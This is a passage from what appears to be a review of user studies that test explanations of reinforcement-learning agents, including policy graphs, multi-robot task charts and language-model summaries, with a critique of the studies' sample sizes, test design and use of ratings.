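The rise from 3% to 87% is larger than any gain from clips in the experiments above, but the task made a large gain likely. Random guesses among three actions would be right 33% of the time, so people without a graph must have shared a mistaken expectation, probably that the car would accelerate toward the flag. McCalmon and colleagues chose Mountain Car because its solution is counterintuitive, and they picked the three test frames by hand. People would need less help in states where the agent does what they expect.

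Participants could also read the answer off the graph once they knew the node. Real users would have to find the node themselves, so the share who got both questions right, 70%, is a better guide to how useful the graph would be. The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest to answer. Among all participants, the figures were 70% and 16%.

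The difference in results between the graphs may be due more to labels than to how the methods group states. Neither of the other graphs had written labels, although Topin and Veloso's method can describe each node by its features. Without these descriptions, only one of 39 people found the right node. Even among the 19 people who found the right node in the graph by Zahavy and colleagues, only seven then predicted the right action, about as many as we would expect from guessing.

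In a second study, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*) invited 50 students to ask "what if" questions about an agent. At least 68.2% of users became more confident that they understood its behavior. This is weak evidence of better understanding, because confidence corresponded poorly to accuracy in the Pac-Man and Frogger studies.

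### Charts of what a team of robots does

A graph quickly becomes unwieldy when several agents act at once, because each combination of their situations is a separate state. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) studied three search-and-rescue robots that sometimes have to work together in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The graph of the team's policy had 63 states and 577 transitions even after it was simplified.

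Their method therefore shows only the most likely path from start to finish. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, but standard route-finding algorithms add distances. The method therefore gives each transition of probability T a length of −log T, so that the shortest route is the most likely path. A chart shows this path, with a row for each robot and a column for each stage at which the team completes a task. In the paper's example, a drone and a ground robot rescue a victim, two ground robots then clear an obstacle, and the drone then puts out a fire.

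Even the most likely path may be uncommon. The path in this example has eight states, so if each of its seven transitions had a probability of 80%, the team would follow the whole path only 21% of the time. A viewer who sees one chart without probabilities could easily mistake it for a fixed plan.

The 116 participants answered two questions using charts and two using animations. Both formats showed the most likely path, so the study is a good test of presentation. On average, they answered 1.8 out of two questions correctly with charts and 0.9 out of two with animations (p ≤ 0.01).

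Boggess and colleagues describe the test as paired, but its 462 degrees of freedom match a count of 464 separate answers rather than 116 people. Correcting this would not change the conclusion. A properly paired test would give a t statistic of about 9.7, far larger than chance would plausibly produce, even if individual differences varied as much as the reported standard deviations allow.

The questions mainly test whether people can find information. One question is which robots are required to remove an obstacle, and the chart shows the two that did it in the same column. Someone watching the animation has to notice both robots at the right moment. Strictly speaking, neither format is enough to answer the question, because a single path shows which robots removed the obstacle but not whether another pair could have.

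People rated the charts as significantly more complete than the animations, but the other six ratings, including satisfaction and trust, did not differ significantly. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked watching the robots move, even though they learned less from it.

The same participants took a second test that was closer to prediction. They read a short rule about when robots do something, such as when one rescues a victim, and applied it to a map. They averaged 5.2 correct answers out of six with rules that included the cooperation a task requires, and 2.3 with rules from an older method. Judging by the sample questions, guessing would get about 2.4 right, so the older rules may not have helped at all. A written rule can help people predict behavior in a new situation, but only if it includes the conditions that matter there.

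### When separate graphs suggest the wrong teamwork

The 2022 method assumes that one policy controls the whole team. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) point out in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that when each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, drawing one graph per robot and showing them side by side can mislead people about what the robots do together.

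Suppose that in every run, one of three robots fights a fire while the other two rescue a victim. If each robot fights the fire in a third of the runs, its most likely task is rescuing the victim. Three separate graphs, each highlighting one robot's most likely task, would all be accurate, but a reader could conclude from them that all three robots rescue the victim and none fights the fire, which never happens.

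The new method instead combines the robots' records from each run into one diagram of task order, called a Hasse diagram:

1. It lists the tasks each robot completed, in order.
2. It draws one node per task and writes in it the names of all the robots that did the task.
3. It draws an arrow from each robot's task to that robot's next task.
4. It removes arrows that only repeat what a longer chain of arrows already shows.

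For example, suppose robots 1 and 2 clear an obstacle together, then robot 1 joins robot 3 to rescue a victim and robot 2 fights a fire. The diagram has arrows from the obstacle to the victim and from the obstacle to the fire. The robots share no clock, so their records don't show whether the rescue or the firefighting came first, and the diagram has no arrow between those two tasks.

A study of twenty people compared this method with side-by-side policy graphs. Participants saw the method's Hasse diagrams converted into tables of who did what, with written rules about order. These covered the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. People answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries (71%) and 3.1 with the side-by-side graphs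 (52%; p ≤ 0.01).

This supports the argument that people struggle to work out teamwork from separate graphs. But the formats also differed in ways unrelated to teamwork, since one was a table with written rules and the other a set of flowcharts. Presenting the separate graphs as tables would have made a cleaner comparison.

The method may also work less well for larger teams. With nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so the three "most frequent" plans would cover only 3% of the runs. Boggess and colleagues emphasize that their diagrams are small, with eight nodes in this setting against 534 for the separate graphs, but each diagram covers one run while the separate graphs cover all 100.

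In a second study, 21 people did much better with written explanations that included uncertain conditions, such as a task that "may" need to come first. The comparison explanations left these out, but some questions had "maybe" as a possible answer or asked for every task that *could* happen next. The questions therefore partly tested information that only one group had.

### Summaries written by a language model

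Admoni and colleagues' system, SySLLM, gives a language model a written log of the agent's runs and a description of the task. It instructs the model to look for recurring behavior, inconsistencies and signs of how far the agent can see. The model writes ten summaries, and another program converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system averages these lists, ranks the summaries by distance from the average and keeps the fifth closest. Admoni and colleagues found that summaries close to the average tend to be too general, while distant ones contain details that apply only to particular situations.

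The published version, *From Actions to Words* by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), adds a way to handle longer records. The system splits a record into parts, summarizes each part and then summarizes the summaries.

To check the accuracy of SySLLM's summaries, the researchers asked graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent's behavior and write their own summaries. On average across eight agents, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. All the students rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls."

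Two minutes of video isn't enough to catch every error in a summary. The preprint includes the full summary of an agent that fetches a key and unlocks a door. The summary refers to 70 runs, but the record contained 50; the wrong number may come from the limit of 70 steps per run. A more serious error is the inference that the agent has to move closer to distant objects to detect them. According to the preprint, this agent could see every square in front of it, but someone relying on the summary might expect it to miss a distant key in plain view. The experts still accepted 86% of the points in this summary.

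The user study had 192 participants and compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects clips that are important and varied. Participants first watched two minutes of an agent's behavior, then rated a summary from each method. They rated SySLLM's written summary higher on every measure, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior.

Some participants liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did. One had been puzzled by an agent that "seems to turn random corners" and was satisfied with the summary's explanation. But the language model's input contained only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons in the summary were the model's inferences, which participants had no way to check.

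Next, participants saw a text or video summary of each of three agents and matched it to one of three 20-second videos. Both groups beat the 33% expected from guessing for every agent, with no significant difference between the groups. The accuracy figures below are rough estimates for both groups combined, calculated from the published test statistics assuming equal group sizes.

| Agent | Estimated accuracy, both groups | Odds ratio between groups | p-value |
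|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | About 90% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random | 45% to 75% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 70% to 85% | 1.39 | 0.39 |

Admoni and colleagues don't state the direction of the odds ratios. If the ratios are the text group's odds divided by the video group's, the text group did slightly worse for the first two agents and slightly better for the third. They say the text worked as well as the video or better, but the study can't establish that. With about 96 people per group and accuracy around 75%, it could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

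For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. The strong preference for text may likewise come from how clear it feels rather than how much people learn from it.

Matching a summary to a video is also much easier than predicting an action. The random agent repeatedly opens and closes doors and drops keys without using them, so a reader who knows this can pick out its video without being able to say what it will do next. As in the studies of goal recognition from clips, people only had to tell a few very different agents apart. In a harder test, people would see a new room and predict where the agent will go, or whether it will fail to find the key.

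No 2025 or 2026 experiment appears to have tested whether people predict a language-model agent's actions better after reading a summary of its general behavior. The closest is *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which people see a language model's answer to one question and guess its yes-or-no answer to a follow-up. They guess first without an explanation and then with one that describes the model's reasoning about the follow-up. Such an explanation can help with that question, but a supervisor would also need to know what the model tends to do in situations nobody has asked about yet.

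## How much the experiments' designs can show

Most papers that propose a way of explaining reinforcement-learning agents don't test it on people. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers published up to 2024 (23%), and only 55 papers compared their explanations with another method's. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier review by Milani and colleagues found user studies in 16 of 74 papers (22%). Figures for explainable AI as a whole vary more, probably because reviewers count different papers. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives 0.7%, but cites a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five involved users.

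Studies that involve people often ask for their opinions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes user studies as a way to gauge whether participants find an explanation coherent and sufficient. Some recent work also includes a test. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's next action from a readable version of its policy, then watch clips and rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 5. The paper calls the rating task "trust calibration", but a rating alone can't show whether people trust the agent when they should.

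Some researchers prefer measures that don't involve people. *XRL-Bench* (2024) argues that human evaluation is expensive and may reward explanations for being persuasive. The concern about persuasiveness is a good objection to ratings but a weaker one to prediction tests, because a persuasive but misleading summary should lower people's scores.

### How many answers a study needs

In Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man study, people chose the better agent 54% of the time after random clips and 70% of the time after HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries. Suppose a new study wants to detect a difference of that size. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the expected size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of independent answers needed in each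 group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With rates of 54% and 70%, the formula gives about 143 answers per group. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a rise from 65% to 70%, would take far more, nearly 1,400 per group.

A study can't reach 143 independent answers by asking 48 people three questions each. Someone who has misunderstood the game, or is clicking at random, will probably do badly on all three, so the second and third answers add less information than answers from new people would. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, then N answers are worth only

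$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The table applies this to 33 people per group who answer three questions each, roughly the size of Huber and colleagues' groups.

| Correlation between one person's answers | Independent answers that 99 are worth | Chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 64% | 48 |
| 0.2 | 71 | 50% | 67 |
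| 1 | 33 | 26% | 143 |

Repeated answers are still worth collecting because they make each person's score more precise. If everyone tries both methods, researchers can also compare each person's results under the two. But it is wrong to analyze the answers as if each came from a different person.

With a correlation of 0.2, a study of this size would miss a real 16-point benefit half the time. If it found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16 points worse to 16 points better. Many of the nonsignificant results in this field are therefore weak evidence that a summary doesn't help. Small studies also inflate positive results. In this example, a difference has to be at least about 16 points to reach significance, so nearly every significant result would overstate a true benefit of 16 points.

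Researchers can learn more from a null result if they decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set this threshold at 10 percentage points for an experiment where 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations of varying accuracy. One pair of groups differed by 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss as large as the threshold. Another pair differed by 6.6 points, and they called that result inconclusive because they could neither confirm a loss nor rule out a large one.

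Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size, but 68% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Some recent studies are more open about their limits. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) had only 38 participants in three groups, and describes itself as exploratory and able to detect only large effects. With 14 people in each of its two larger groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

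The sample size a study needs depends partly on the task. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) estimates that the same six-group design would need 154 participants for a credit-risk task and 22,395 for another dataset. The paper attributes the larger number to noisier results, but it based both estimates on the differences observed in its own study, so the larger number could also mean that the six conditions hardly differed on that task.

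### One summary for a whole method

Many of the experiments test a method with a single summary per agent, and adding participants can't make up for this. If summaries made by one method vary in quality with standard deviation σₛ, and people's scores vary with standard deviation σₚ, the standard error of the method's average score is approximately

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}}$$

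where k is the number of summaries and n the number of people. Suppose σₛ is 8 percentage points. With one summary, the standard error can't fall below 8 points even with a million participants. With ten, the summaries contribute only about 2.5 points.

The best argument for a fixed summary is that everyone sees the same clips, so researchers can trace a common mistake to a particular clip, as Amitai and Amir did with the frog that jumped back and forth. Adding material can also have drawbacks. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), which discusses the same problem in media research, notes that extra versions take time and money to make, and that people who see several may get tired or be influenced by the order.

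These demands are smaller for policy summaries because an algorithm makes the summaries. Researchers could run the algorithm on ten separate sets of recordings and show each participant one of the ten results, so nobody would have to watch more clips. The analysis should then treat both participants and summaries as samples from larger populations, which *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains is necessary for generalizing to new ones. To draw conclusions about other agents, the researchers would also need to train several agents of each kind.

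### Test questions chosen by the method's designers

Researchers who develop a method usually also write the test for it, and may unintentionally favor questions that suit the method. But they have good reason to choose questions by hand. Questions about random moments on a highway would mostly test whether people know that cars hold their speed, and a question is useful only if the researchers know the right answer.

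The choice of agents can strongly affect how useful an explanation appears. Towers and colleagues trained four Pac-Man agents with different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. When the explanation was a forecast of the agent's future rewards, people were right 50.5% of the time for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but close to chance for the other three. Only that agent's forecasts included negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. Testing that agent alone would have made the forecasts look far more useful than they were.

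Towers and colleagues used 80 questions, divided equally among the goals, and reported accuracy for each goal. Before making policy summaries, researchers could similarly publish a rule for drawing test states, with quotas for routine, important and unfamiliar states. The states should come from separate recordings, and ideally a different team would apply the rule.

### No group without a summary

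Researchers who want to know which of two summary methods is better can reasonably leave out a group that sees no summary. In a study of 200 people, adding that third group would shrink the other two from 100 people each to about 67, and the smallest difference between the methods that the study could reliably detect would grow by about 22%. Without that group, though, a study such as Lage and colleagues' can't show whether either method is better than no summary.

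One solution is to design the task so that prior knowledge can't help. Baer and colleagues did this by using abstract curves, so that the chance level of 50% could stand in for a group without explanations. Participants given the poorer explanations scored close to 50%, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether these explanations were uninformative or distracting.

That solution won't work for cars, because everyone knows something about them, so a driving study needs a group without a summary as well as one with random clips. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) included a comparable group in a study of apartment prices. In the first experiment, 252 of the 1,250 participants made estimates without help from a model.

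### Crowdworkers and small games

Results from online workers who judge simple games for a few minutes may not apply to engineers who know a system well or to passengers whose safety depends on it. Researchers often don't know their participants' technical background, either. Peters and Carman reviewed 152 studies of lay users and found no sign in 107 of them that anyone had checked it.

A major advantage of small games is that researchers can build an agent with a known goal or fault and score every answer exactly. Crowdworkers also make large samples affordable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which workers with good approval ratings provided data comparable to those from university and commercial panels. This is reassuring about the workers' honesty and effort, but it doesn't make them a substitute for experts.

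A sensible compromise would be to compare many methods on crowdworkers and then test the best few on the people who would use them. For the second test, researchers could plant faults in a realistic agent, so that they would still know the right answers. Experts are scarce, so each would probably have to try several methods, with different faults each time.

### Do prediction tests forecast real decisions?

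Even a well-run prediction test may not show whether an explanation improves decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgments either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

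In the first experiment, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations alone and 65 also saw explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
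| Preferred, when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred, when judging meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Similar meals helped people catch the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01), but the prediction test had not shown that they would. People's preferences also reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it. They repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

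The comparison with the group that saw no explanations is weaker. Explanations appeared to raise accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02), but the test's degrees of freedom match 2,016 separate answers rather than 84 people. Each person gave 24 answers, and a correlation of just 0.05 between answers from the same person would raise the p-value to about 0.12. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem, since it uses each person's own scores under both.

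Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found a similar mismatch in preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who saw a simple two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they followed its advice no more closely than others did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula were also less likely to correct the model when it greatly overpriced two unusual apartments. In a later experiment, a note saying the apartments were unusual largely removed this disadvantage, so the formula may have distracted people from the apartments themselves.

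Baer and colleagues argue that prediction is a "minimal requirement" because an explanation that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting probably won't improve their decisions in practice. This makes a failed prediction test more informative than a successful one. But even failure isn't conclusive, because a person may notice a serious fault, such as a car's tendency to hit barriers, without being able to predict the car's next turn.

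The meal and apartment studies gave participants advice on one decision at a time and did not test policy summaries. Someone supervising a car has to anticipate what it will do next, so prediction scores may be a better guide to take-over decisions than to the use of advice. To test this, researchers could give the same summaries to two randomly chosen groups, one predicting the agent and the other supervising it. They would need to compare several summary methods, because two methods would rank in the same order in both groups half the time by chance.

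### Ratings as a guide to performance

People's ratings of explanations have been a worse guide than prediction tests to how well they use them. In the meal study, people preferred the ingredient lists when making their own judgments, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Towers and colleagues' participants said they understood a written description of the agent's next action about as well as a video of its behavior in a similar situation (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5), but they identified the agent's goal 28.7% of the time with the description and 53.0% with the video. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the description, they were right 20.8% of the time. The Pac-Man and Frogger studies found similar mismatches between confidence and accuracy.

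Ratings may be least reliable when an explanation is poor. In Baer and colleagues' study, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when explanations were fully correct, and mostly near zero otherwise. In the two groups with the least accurate explanations, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although they averaged only 54% and 53% on a test where guessing would give 50%.
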